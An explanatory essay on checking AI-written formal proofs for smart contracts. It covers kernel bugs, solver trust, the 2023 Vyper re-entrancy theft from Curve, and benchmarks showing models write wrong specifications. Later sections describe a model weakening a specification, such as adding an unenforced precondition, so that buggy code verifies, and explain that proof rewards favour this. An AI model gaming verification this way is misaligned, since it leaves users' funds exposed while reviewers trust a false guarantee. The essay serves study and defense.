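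The claim about second checkers weakened two days later, when de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all of the mistakes from Selsam's first search. These were test cases built to expose bugs, not false theorems that people had believed, but they show that a second kernel can stop an attack that the first one misses. Paulson's argument for small kernels is harder to answer, because every Lean bug described above except the runtime bug was in the kernel's own code.

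A second kernel helps only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author, Mario Carneiro, had ported that code from the official kernel. Independence also gives less protection against an attacker who can study both programs. A false proof would rarely get past two kernels that failed at random, but a capable model can look for a proof that exploits a bug in each.

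A kernel that has been proved correct avoids part of this problem. Con-leche is a Lean kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem states that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` if set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

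Two weak points remain. The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, though other kernels can recheck it. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could also make the compiled con-leche behave differently from the program in the theorem. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron depends on a different compiler, and the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both compilers.

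De Moura writes that the current method for checking proofs with external kernels does not scale to projects of tens of millions of lines, and Lean's developers are working on checking such projects in smaller pieces.

### Solvers and answers without proofs

Most users of Dafny, Verus and the Certora Prover cannot recheck their results in this way. When the solver behind these tools returns a failing case, anyone can run the contract on it. When it finds none, it usually returns only `unsat`, meaning that nothing satisfies the formula, and the tool reports the function as verified. The solver may have taken millions of steps to reach that result, but users don't ordinarily receive a record of them.

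Someone who doubts a solver's answer can check it with a newer version or a different solver. This may expose a bug in the first solver, but it cannot expose a mistake in the verifier's translation from code to formulas, because the second solver still works on formulas the verifier produced.

Lean's kernel caught an error made by `grind`, a tactic that searches for proofs much as a solver does. Before version 4.33.0, `grind` could treat two forms of the same constant as different values, and in one case it built a proof on that error. The kernel rejected the proof, so the user saw a failure instead of a false theorem. Without a kernel check, a similar fault in a solver could lead a verifier to approve a faulty contract. A model that keeps rewriting its annotations until the verifier succeeds has many chances to trigger such a fault, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

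Some solvers, such as cvc5, can produce a proof for a separate program to check. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic, which handles machine arithmetic, checks a certificate from the solver it calls. Such proofs can be very long for large formulas, and solvers cannot produce them for every kind of reasoning, so automated verifiers seldom require them.

### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, responded on 12 November with the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that sets out four questions to ask of a Lean repository, particularly an AI-generated one:

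1. *Does the Lean statement match the informal one?* Buzzard gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. A statement can also depend on a great deal of other code. Axiom, an AI company, announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions.
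2. *Does the code compile?* Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled. Buzzard used a sandbox on the first attempt, since unknown code could delete files.
3. *Does the code prove the theorem as stated?* The shortcuts described earlier, such as `sorry` and added axioms, would make the answer no. Marc Ilunga of the security firm Trail of Bits found a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that it exploited a bug in a function for cutting up strings, not a kernel bug. Printing the axioms that the theorem depends on exposes the trick.
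4. *Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?* Running other kernels on the exported proof is the way to find out.

A computer can settle most of the last three tests, but the first requires a person to understand the statement. Buzzard had no reason to think that the OpenAI papers would fail these tests, but nobody had yet carried out all of the tests on many of the papers.

### Re-checking the proof of a deployed contract

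A proof is a file that anyone can recheck, even if the contract it describes can never change. If someone discovers a kernel bug years after deployment, users can check the old proof with repaired kernels. If the repaired kernels accept it, the bug no longer casts doubt on the theorem.

Re-checking is easier if the developer has kept the proof in working order. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes re-checking 26 files of Lean proofs cited on a website written by AI models. Two of the files no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0 because newer releases had changed how certain tactics behave. Eight theorems in other files now depended on an additional standard axiom, although nobody had edited them. After repairs that left every theorem statement unchanged, all the kernels in `lake check --paranoid` accepted all 26 files. Only one of the site's 25 sets of proof-checking instructions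 had specified the Lean version. A developer who publishes a proof with a contract should record the exact version, or a later user may mistake a change in Lean for a fault in the proof.

If a kernel rejects the proof because it is invalid, the theorem is unproven but may still be true. The developer can look for a new proof, and the attempt may show either that the contract is sound or where it fails. The owner of an upgradeable contract can fix a fault found this way. If the contract is immutable, the developer can only warn users to withdraw their money, and an attacker who studies the same failed proof may find the fault first. Running every available kernel before deployment is therefore worth the small effort, since an invalid proof found then causes only a delay.

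## Whether the proof is about the deployed code

If every available kernel accepts the proof about `transfer`, the theorem is true of a mathematical function on a table of balances. Users' money depends on the bytecode at an address, so the second premise of the safety argument is that this bytecode matches the function.

### From Solidity to bytecode

A contract reaches the blockchain in several steps. A proof made at one step doesn't cover mistakes introduced in later steps, so anyone who relies on the proof has to trust those steps.

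1. *Source code.* The developer writes Solidity. A proof at this level needs a formal semantics of Solidity, and the language's official documentation defines it in prose. Somebody has to turn that prose into mathematics correctly.
2. *Intermediate code.* The compiler can first translate the source into Yul, a smaller language in which it optimises the program. Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) describes a Lean semantics of Yul. Yul had no official tests, so the company wrote a small set by hand. A verified compiler from Yul to bytecode was still only an idea for later work.
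3. *Bytecode.* The EVM has no tables, only numbered storage slots of 256 bits each. The compiler puts each entry of `balance` into a slot whose number is a hash of the holder's address and the table's position. The line that credits the recipient becomes a hash, a read, an addition with an overflow check, and a write. The compiler must get all of these right, and no two entries may share a slot.
4. *Deployment.* A piece of code that runs once stores the finished bytecode at an address, and may first fill in values such as the address of another contract. The stored bytes are public, so users can compare them with the bytes in the proof.
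5. *Execution.* The computers in the network run the bytecode with several independently written programs. The semantics in the proof has to agree with what those programs do.

### Correct source, wrong bytecode

The Vyper fault of 2023 occurred at the third step. When a contract sends ether, Ethereum's currency, to another contract, the recipient's code runs before the sender's function has finished. The recipient can then call back into the sender before the sender has finished updating its records, which is called re-entrancy. Developers can guard against this in Vyper by marking functions `@nonreentrant` with the name of a lock. Functions that name the same lock are meant to share one storage slot. Each function sets the slot when it starts and clears it when it ends, and none can start while the slot is set.

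Vyper versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 gave every function marked `@nonreentrant` its own lock slot, even when functions shared a lock name. The lock still stopped a function from re-entering itself, but a caller could enter a different function that should have been locked. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows the error in decompiled bytecode, where `add_liquidity` checks slot 0 and `remove_liquidity` checks slot 2.

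On 30 July 2023 thieves used the fault against several pools on Curve, an exchange where users deposit pairs of currencies and receive pool tokens as their share. In the first theft, the attacker deposited 40,000 ether and received about 32,400 pool tokens. The attacker then began a withdrawal and, when the pool sent out the ether, deposited another 40,000 before the pool had updated its records. The pool calculated the new share from the old figures and issued about 82,200 tokens. The attacker profited by about $11 million.

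The $52 million figure for the total loss comes from early press reports such as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023), *Benevolent hacker pulls back $5.4 million targeted in $52 million Curve Finance*. International Business Times later reported a loss of about $62 million, 70% of which Curve had recovered. The higher figure fits the amounts taken from individual pools, which include the $5.4 million that a friendly hacker took and returned.

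The Vyper team's post-mortem traces the fault to a rewrite of the code that assigns storage slots. The rewrite dropped a check for whether a lock already had a slot, and the compiler's tests never called one locked function from inside another. The developers repaired the fault in version 0.3.1, about four months after introducing it, but in the first repair they described the problem as wasted storage. Nobody realised what the fault meant for contracts already in use or warned their owners. Curve's pools were immutable, so it could not pause them when the thefts began.

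A proof about the pools' source code would not have helped. It would have assumed that `@nonreentrant` works as the manual describes, and the theorem would have been true under that assumption. An attempted proof about the bytecode would have failed, because the two functions check different slots.

### Models written by a language model

The easiest way to model a program is to have a language model read the code and rewrite it in Lean or in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. Tolmach and Klaus point out that the result is the language model's interpretation of the code. It may leave out an error path or assume that a callback never re-enters, and the proofs will still succeed.

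Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, measured how good such interpretations are. They gave language models eleven real systems, from a lock of 213 lines to the 5,360 lines with which ZooKeeper, a coordination service for groups of servers, elects a leader. The benchmark tests each TLA+ description automatically for four things:

- whether its syntax is valid;
- whether TLC, a tool that explores the states of a TLA+ description, can run it;
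- whether it conforms to the real system;
- whether it preserves the invariants that the system should have.

To test conformance, the researchers add logging to the real code, run it, and check whether the description allows the steps in the log.

The team reran the benchmark with newer language models and published the results in a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems research. Most models scored near 100% on syntax, but even the latest leading ones averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. They did well on simple locks and badly on distributed systems.

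One of the failures involved Etcd, a database that uses a published protocol called Raft to keep copies of its data in sync across several servers. When the researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd's code, it produced essentially the description in the appendix to the Raft paper. The result passed the syntax check and ran, but contained little that was specific to Etcd.

The other failure was in Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper's election. Each ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from every other server, but the description kept old votes too, so a server that changed its vote could be counted twice. The description also ignored any message from a later election round than the server's own, whereas a real server moves to the later round and then processes the message. A proof about this description would therefore leave out states that the real system reaches in every election.

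These scores are for language models that answer without tools. Specula, an agent that the same team built for this work, now gets full marks on conformance and invariants. A full score means only agreement with the recorded runs. In one test, no run had used a particular lock operation, so the benchmark could not assess the description of that operation.

### Mechanical translation and verified compilers

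A conventional program can do the translation instead, following a semantics of the source language. It can have bugs too, but Tolmach and Klaus note that such bugs are easier to deal with. Correcting one faulty translation rule fixes every translation that uses it, whereas correcting a language model's output fixes only that output. Researchers can also prove a translator correct by showing that it translates each construct of the language correctly and extending the result to whole programs by induction. CompCert, a C compiler, has such a proof.

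Translators rarely support a whole language. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a pipeline that uses the tool Aeneas to turn Rust into Lean, an approach developers also use for cryptographic code. Where Aeneas can't handle a feature, the engineers write their own model of that fragment and add compile-time checks to tie it to the original. These fragments need the closest reading because a person or a language model, rather than Aeneas, wrote them.

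The proofs about SP1, the system for zero-knowledge proofs of program runs, also start from a mechanical extraction. A review on the Ethereum Foundation's website lists their unproved assumptions, which include the correctness of Lean's kernel, the extraction, a translation of the official RISC-V specification, and the mechanism that joins statements proved about separate parts of the system.

A verified compiler would remove the need to trust the third step in the list above. Such compilers exist for C and a few other languages, but they produce slower code. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* quotes figures from CompCert's website showing that its code runs 10% to 20% slower than optimised code from GCC, a standard C compiler. The article calls this a blocker for people who want to produce a zero-knowledge proof of a whole Ethereum block within seconds.

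### A proof about 86 bytes

The third way to link proof and program is to leave out the source language and prove the theorem about the machine code. In the *evm-smith* experiment, Claude did this for a small contract modelled on Wrapped Ether (WETH), which issues tokens in exchange for ether. Claude wrote both the contract, as 86 bytes of bytecode, and the Lean proof. The developer described the contract and the property to be proved in ordinary language, and read the bytecode and the main theorems.

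The contract has two functions. `deposit` credits the caller with as many tokens as the ether received, and `withdraw` takes tokens back and pays out the same amount of ether. Let S be the sum of all token balances in the contract's storage and B the ether it holds. The property is solvency:

S ≤ B

The theorem covers a whole transaction. If S ≤ B before the transaction and the EVM processes it successfully, then S ≤ B afterwards, no matter which other contracts take part or how often they call back.

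Re-entrancy is the difficult part, and the proof depends on the order of two instructions. When a user withdraws an amount a, the contract checks that the user has enough tokens, writes the lower balance to storage, and only then sends the ether. When the recipient's code starts to run, both sides of S ≤ B have fallen by a, so the inequality still holds. If the recipient calls back into the contract, that call also starts from a solvent state, so the same argument applies, and by induction it covers calls nested to any depth. If the contract sent the ether first, the recipient could call back while its old token balance was still in storage and withdraw repeatedly.

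The theorem rests on five assumptions about the blockchain:

- The 86 bytes really are at the contract's address.
- No contract uses the `SELFDESTRUCT` instruction to destroy this one during the transaction. Since an Ethereum upgrade called Cancun, this can no longer happen to a contract deployed earlier.
- The contract still has its code after the EVM has moved the incoming ether and before the code runs.
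- The contract is solvent at that same moment.
- The recipient's ether balance does not overflow when the contract pays it.

The fourth needs the closest scrutiny because it assumes the property itself at an intermediate point. It should hold, since an incoming payment only raises B. The proof also takes as axioms that Ethereum's built-in functions do not change account records and that no newly created contract ever gets this contract's address.

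The semantics, rather than any of these assumptions, defines what the 86 bytes do. It is a version of Nethermind's Lean model of the EVM. Nethermind first followed the Yellow Paper, Ethereum's formal description, but found that it sometimes conflicts with the official tests. Nethermind then followed the tests where the two differed, and the model passes 22,330 of 22,332. This is strong evidence that the model matches the EVM, as the similar results for Card and Marmsoler's semantics were for theirs. But the tests are for the Cancun version of Ethereum's rules, and a later upgrade can change what unchanged bytecode does.

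Solvency is also a modest guarantee. The theorem places no requirements on failed transactions, so a contract that refused every withdrawal would satisfy it. According to the developer, if a payment to a user fails, the user's token balance still goes down and the inequality still holds.

Claude wrote about 6,800 lines of Lean specific to this 86-byte contract, about 80 lines per byte, plus about 18,000 lines that other contracts could largely reuse. The proofs took 30 to 50 sessions, and Claude often gave up and had to be told to continue. The real WETH contract has more functions, and the project's README, *EVM-Smith*, warns readers not to deploy code based on it.

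### Proofs about processor instructions

The idea for evm-smith came from Yoichi Hirai's project *evm.asm*, in which AI agents write an Ethereum block checker in RISC-V assembly, with Lean proofs. The program is meant to run inside a system that produces a zero-knowledge proof of its execution. Such a proof covers the instructions that ran but not any compiler that produced them, so a compiler bug could make a valid proof misleading.

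The project has proved individual EVM instructions correct. For example, its 256-bit AND takes 17 RISC-V instructions, and the theorem proves that the code produces the right result within 17 steps. Other parts, such as those that decode transactions, have only been tested against a reference program. Proofs tie the project's definitions of RISC-V instructions to the official RISC-V model. But its specification of the whole block checker is its own translation of Ethereum's reference code, and according to the README, using that specification to justify the program is circular. The team is asking for a specification written by somebody else. It is also reconsidering the whole approach because a verified compiler called Pancake looks promising.

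*Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (Hirai, 2026) recommends starting with languages simple enough to describe in a few pages, so that readers can compare the formal definitions with what they know. RISC-V comes close to that, but x86 does not. Anthropic and Theorem also chose RISC-V for their no-crash proofs.

Zellic and V12's project shows how much extra work x86 takes. On Linux, the standard C library, glibc, runs a long start-up routine before a program's own code starts and picks versions of common functions that suit the processor. On the processor the team chose, the routine for comparing two strings has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent in the smaller RISC-V library has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. Leip explains that the team accepts this extra work because a proof about the binary rules out compiler bugs and needs a smaller trusted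 base.

The theorem covers every run of the program from launch to exit. It guarantees that any run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way, but it does not rule out a run crashing or getting stuck during start-up. Like the RISC-V theorems, it applies only to a single-threaded program that includes all its libraries. It assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's development machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. A smart contract's developer has an easier task here, since every computer on the network must execute the same bytecode in the same way.

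### Refinement and differential testing

When a proof is about a simple model, a second proof can connect the model to the real program. This is a refinement proof, and it shows that everything the program can do is something the model can do. Let C be the program and A the model. The author chooses a relation R between their states and proves two facts:

1. For every starting state of C there is a related starting state of A.
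2. If state c of C is related to state a of A, and C can move from c to c′, then A can move from a, in zero or more steps, to some a′ related to c′.

By induction, every run of C then has a matching run of A, so an invariant of A carries over to C. The ZooKeeper description does not meet the second condition, because the real server can take a step that has no match in the description.

For `transfer`, C is the bytecode with its storage slots, A is the function on the table of balances, and R holds when each slot contains the matching entry. Between the two writes, the sender's slot has decreased but the recipient's has not yet increased, so the storage matches neither the old table nor the new one. The proof's author can treat the call as a single step because no other code runs between the writes. If the function sent ether at that point, the recipient's code could act on the half-updated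 storage, and a single-step model would not capture this.

The 2009 proof of seL4 was a refinement proof down to the C code. According to Spinale's *seL4's Binary Verification Story* (2025), the team extended it to the compiled binary in 2013 through translation validation, which checks the output of one compilation instead of proving the compiler correct. The method suits immutable contracts because the developer compiles the final version only once.

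Differential testing takes less work. The tester runs the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compares the results, as Anthropic's project did with its Python interpreter. The model must be able to run. This method would have exposed the Vyper fault only if the generated inputs had included a contract that called one locked function from inside another, a case missing from the compiler's own tests.

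### Bugs at the boundary of the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that already had machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, which the proofs covered and which are notoriously hard to get right. Users of four comparable systems without proofs had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year.

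Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for instance, relied on each network read returning a complete request, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. Another Verdi crash occurred in verified code, whose proof did not cover memory use. That code ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

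Three bugs were in the verification tools. In IronFleet, the program that ran the verifier could miss a solver crash and report that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood. The remaining two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that prevents repeats, and the system still passed verification.

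The sample is small, and the systems were prototypes. But Fonseca and colleagues cite a similar result for compilers. An earlier study found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, in parts that its proof did not cover.

Most of the bugs occurred in a few hundred lines at the edge of the verified code. The researchers' testing toolkit concentrates on those lines and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A smart contract has no disk or network code of its own. Its boundary consists mainly of calls to other contracts, which a proof usually replaces with assumptions about their behavior. Before deployment, a developer can test those assumptions by running the final bytecode against the contracts it will call.

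## How specifications go wrong, and how often models write wrong ones

If every kernel accepts a proof and the model matches the deployed bytecode exactly, then the theorem is true of the program that holds the money. The third premise of the safety argument is that this theorem rules out the outcomes people want to prevent.

### Four faults

A specification has an assumption A(x) about the input x and a conclusion C(x, y) about the input and the result y. The people who need the program have certain inputs in mind, each with one or more right results. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search task to show how a specification can miss that intention. The program receives a sorted list of at least one number, and a number k. It must return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is not in the list. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, it must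 return 1.

- *The conclusion is too weak.* For some real input, C accepts a wrong result. Suppose C requires only that the list holds k at the returned position. For k = 20 it accepts position 3, although the right answer is 1.
- *The conclusion is too strong.* For some real input, C rejects a right result. Suppose C requires the result to be a position in the list. For k = 24 it rejects −1, the right answer.
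- *The assumption excludes real inputs.* A is false for some real input. Suppose A requires every number to be larger than the one before it. This rules out the list above, which contains 20 three times.
- *Nothing satisfies the assumption.* A is false for every input. Suppose the author wants an increasing list and writes "for all positions i and j, item i is smaller than item j", but forgets to add that i comes before j. When i and j are the same position, an item has to be smaller than itself, so no list qualifies.

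These faults differ in how much harm they do. If the conclusion is too weak or the assumption excludes real inputs, a checker can accept a faulty program. If nothing satisfies the assumption, a checker will accept any program, including one that always returns 7. A conclusion that is too strong is usually noticed because a correct program fails the check. If a program does pass, the proof still rules out the wrong results.

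A specification can also assume too little about its input. If the author forgets to require a sorted list, no one can verify a binary search against the specification, but any program that passed verification would work on more inputs than needed. Some of the measurements below count this as an error, so not every specification counted as wrong would have let a bad program through.

All four definitions take people's intention as given, but a vault can do exactly what its designers intended and still lose money to a clever trader.

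### A transfer to oneself

The token transfer discussed earlier lowers the sender's balance before it reads the recipient's. The following version reads both balances first:

```
function transfer(address to, uint256 amount) external {
    uint256 fromBalance = balance[msg.sender];
    uint256 toBalance = balance[to];
    require(fromBalance >= amount);
    balance[msg.sender] = fromBalance - amount;
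    balance[to] = toBalance + amount;
}
```

The function correctly transfers tokens between two different addresses. But if a user with 100 tokens sends 30 to their own address, both variables hold 100. The function writes 70 and then overwrites it with 130, so the transfer creates 30 tokens. Sending the whole balance doubles it, and ten such calls turn 100 tokens into 102,400.

The triple from the first section, that a transfer leaves the total supply at T, is false for this function. A verifier will report a failing case in which sender and recipient are the same. A language model that has to get the proof accepted can now repair the function, or it can add one line to the specification:

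requires msg.sender ≠ to

The proof succeeds with this assumption. When the addresses differ, the first write doesn't change the recipient's balance, so `toBalance` is still correct when the function uses it, and the two changes cancel. The theorem is true, but the deployed function doesn't check that the addresses differ, and anyone can call it with their own address as the recipient.

Reviewers can easily overlook the new line, since few people would think of sending tokens to themselves. Such a line is harmless inside a fully verified program, where the verifier checks that every caller meets a function's precondition. But anyone can call a contract's external functions, and no tool checks the callers' code beforehand. An assumption about an external function's arguments is safe only if the function enforces it, for example with `require(msg.sender != to)`.

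A careful specification treats self-transfers separately, because one balance cannot both fall by 30 and rise by 30. In its conclusion, it requires the sender and recipient to differ only for the clause about individual balances, so the clause about total supply still covers every call. If that condition is moved into the assumption, neither clause covers self-transfers.

### A false claim that becomes provable

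A variable's type can be enough to make an assumption impossible. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) studied autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical language into formal statements. In one case, a correct reasoning step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers made the step false by changing the number 45 in it to 51. (If 3ˣ = 5, then, for instance, 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 5 = 45.) They gave both versions to Kimina, a model trained to write Lean statements.

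Kimina declared x a real number in the correct version, where 3ˣ = 5 has a solution, roughly 1.46. In the false version, it declared x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any conclusion follows from an assumption that cannot be satisfied, including the one with 51. A prover can therefore prove the false version, and a reader who sees only that Lean accepted the proof will believe a false claim.

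Cornish and colleagues call it silent correction when a system translates a false input into a true statement, and error induction when it translates a true input into a false one. To measure both, they took 12,784 reasoning steps from human-checked mathematical solutions and had GPT-5.2 alter each step slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and another model tried to prove or refute every translation. The method doesn't need a person or a language model to judge the translations, but it does depend on the altered steps being false. Three language models judged that 97.8% of them were, and human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9% of a sample.

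All four systems trained specially for translation often silently corrected false steps. Among these four, the systems that were better at translating correct steps made silent corrections more often. The other four, general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made them much less often. The general-purpose models are also far larger, so the special training may not explain the whole difference.

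The method misses some faults. For example, a system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. The measured rates are therefore lower bounds on how often a translation is wrong.

### Running specifications on examples

Agarwal and colleagues had agents write specifications in Verus, each with an assumption and a conclusion, for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Verus normally analyzes a specification without running it, so the researchers extended a feature that compiles specifications into ordinary Rust code. They then ran each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong results, with an average of more than 200 cases per problem. Many of the invalid inputs and wrong results came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. A specification passed only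 if it classified every case correctly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models passed on 21.5% to 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. When the researchers counted only valid inputs and correct results, GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 76.6%, so for nearly one problem in five its specification accepted everything it should have but also something it should have rejected.

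GPT-5.3-Codex often understood the problems it failed to specify correctly. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems where its specification was wrong and its code could also be tested.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested how well six models write Rocq specifications for 164 short Python tasks. Their method, COINS, inserts a test case's input and output into the specification, and a language model tries to prove that the specification accepts that case. A specification has to accept all the right outputs, on average 756 per task, and fails if the prover can show that it accepts any of ten wrong ones. Scores ranged from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

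Most of the failures came before anyone tried a proof, because only 405 of the 984 specifications that the models wrote were valid Rocq. The difficulty of the proofs also lowered the scores of the valid ones. The researchers wrote a specification for each task by hand and had colleagues review it, but only 30.5% of these passed on all the right outputs. The others often failed because the prover was too weak. Giving the models the handwritten specifications in place of their own raised the pass rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points, and giving them a stronger prover raised it by 3.1. The scores can still be used to rank the models, but they don't show how many of the valid specifications were wrong. Every specification that accepted all the right outputs also rejected all the wrong ones, though each task had only ten wrong outputs.

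### Specifications that come with an accepted proof

Neither of these studies required the model to prove a program correct. For a contract with a machine-written proof, the more relevant case is one where a model writes both the specification and the proof, and the verifier accepts them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, collected 13,716 such attempts. Four systems, running five different models, wrote Verus specifications and proofs for 762 Rust functions. Verus accepted about half of the attempts, and the researchers could analyse 7,081 of those. They applied three checks:

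- *Emptiness.* Verus tries to prove that the assumption is never true or that the conclusion always is.
- *Examples.* The specification has to give the right verdict on concrete inputs and results.
- *Comparison.* Verus tries to prove that the specification is equivalent to a reference specification from the benchmark. This takes four implications, one in each direction for the assumption and for the conclusion.

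Only 42.3% of the accepted specifications passed all three checks. Verus found 104 empty ones, about 1.5%. Specifications that left something out were far more common. For example, one function had to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The model's conclusion required the result to have the minimum length but didn't require it to be in the collection. Verus accepted the file, even though the specification allows the answer [9] for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3].

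Some of the other 57.7% may be correct, because the comparison counts against a specification whenever Verus fails to prove an implication, even if the implication is true. The examples give firmer evidence of errors, and 23.6% of the accepted specifications failed at least one. Among the specifications that passed every example, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

A specification can pass the examples and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues also altered copies of good specifications, and in 415 of them weakened the conclusion, for instance by deleting a clause. The examples caught 334 of these, so they missed about a fifth of the faults that are most dangerous for a deployed program. The pass rates on Codeforces problems may be too high for the same reason, although contestants' hacks are tougher tests.

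The benchmark's reference specifications had faults as well. The team flagged 61 of the 762 as suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36 of those. The reference for one function, which finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the answer to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications that models wrote for that function did require it. According to a comment in the file, the omission came from an earlier translation from Dafny.

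The five models in this study, which include GPT-4o and Llama 4, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the study is better evidence of how much an accepted proof reveals about its specification than of how often current models make mistakes.

### An agent whose statements compile

Lean can check that a statement is well formed before anyone tries to prove it. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) compared how often translated statements pass this check with how often they are faithful to the original. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks into Lean. It could draft with a specialised model, search Lean's library and compile its attempts. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% passed the study's test for faithfulness.

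To pass the test, a translation had to compile, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had to grade it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. Because such judges can be wrong, three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed the grading. By majority vote, they found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. So at least 23.8% of the agent's translations compiled but stated something different from the original.

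One of these mistakes came from a convention in Lean's library. The textbook statement is that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's version looks the same, but the library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets every assumption but doesn't contain the identity. One of the three reviewers gave the translation full marks. Program specifications also use library functions, whose definitions for unusual inputs can change what a specification means.

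Newer models do much better at this task. In a single attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% from each. Under the same conditions, 20.7% of GPT-5.2's own translations had been accepted. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations. However, Opus was checking some of its own work, and the review missed about one error in six on earlier translations that people had labelled. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen the statements in training. The improvement is still too large for these weaknesses to explain. It is less clear how far it carries over to software, because program specifications are usually much longer than textbook theorems.

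### What LLM judges miss

Many developers will ask a second language model whether a specification is right. Agarwal and colleagues tested a similar check by having GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one example, about a quarter.

A judge that can see the program may take the program's behavior as the intention, and therefore approve a specification that describes a bug in the code. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a judge gave accepted specifications an average score of 0.93 out of 1 when it read them together with the code, and 0.78 when it compared them with the references instead.

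Two judges from different companies with a strict threshold did better. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, human reviewers checked 116 translations that both judges had accepted and agreed with the judges on 111. But the judges were not independent, since Gemini accepted almost everything that GPT-5.2 did. Both judges and two of the three human reviewers also accepted a statement about convergent series that a later check in Lean showed to be unfaithful. The statement used a library definition that requires absolute convergence, which the textbook had not assumed.

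Judges also raise false alarms, and these matter more as the models being judged improve. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, f the share of good ones the judge rejects, and m the share of bad ones it accepts. The share of rejections that point to a real error is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of the translations are wrong. When only 1% are wrong, the figure falls to 8%, because correct translations far outnumber wrong ones and so account for most rejections. GPT-5.2 also scored two textually identical translations differently, giving one 10 and the other 2. A developer who gets used to overriding false rejections may also override a correct one.

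### Why a reward for finished proofs favors weak statements

An agent that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof, and that also writes the specification, earns the same reward for proving a weaker specification. Adding to a specification's assumption or removing part of its conclusion weakens it. Any proof of the original also yields a proof of the weaker version, so weakening never makes the agent's task harder and often makes it easier. If the code has a bug, the right specification is false and cannot be proved, so the agent must either weaken the specification (a one-line change in the self-transfer example) or fix the code.

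An agent that only makes random mistakes and keeps whatever passes will produce the same pattern. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the calculus theorem that every continuous function f on a non-empty compact set K (for numbers, a closed and bounded set) reaches a maximum. Formally, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. One faulty version leaves out "non-empty". It is false for the empty set, so every attempt to prove it fails and somebody will look for the reason. Another faulty version swaps the order, stating that for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true, since x can be y itself. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed statements, but only the second, which is useless, can be proved. The paper argues that mistakes of this kind are the most likely in practice because the faulty statements remain provable.

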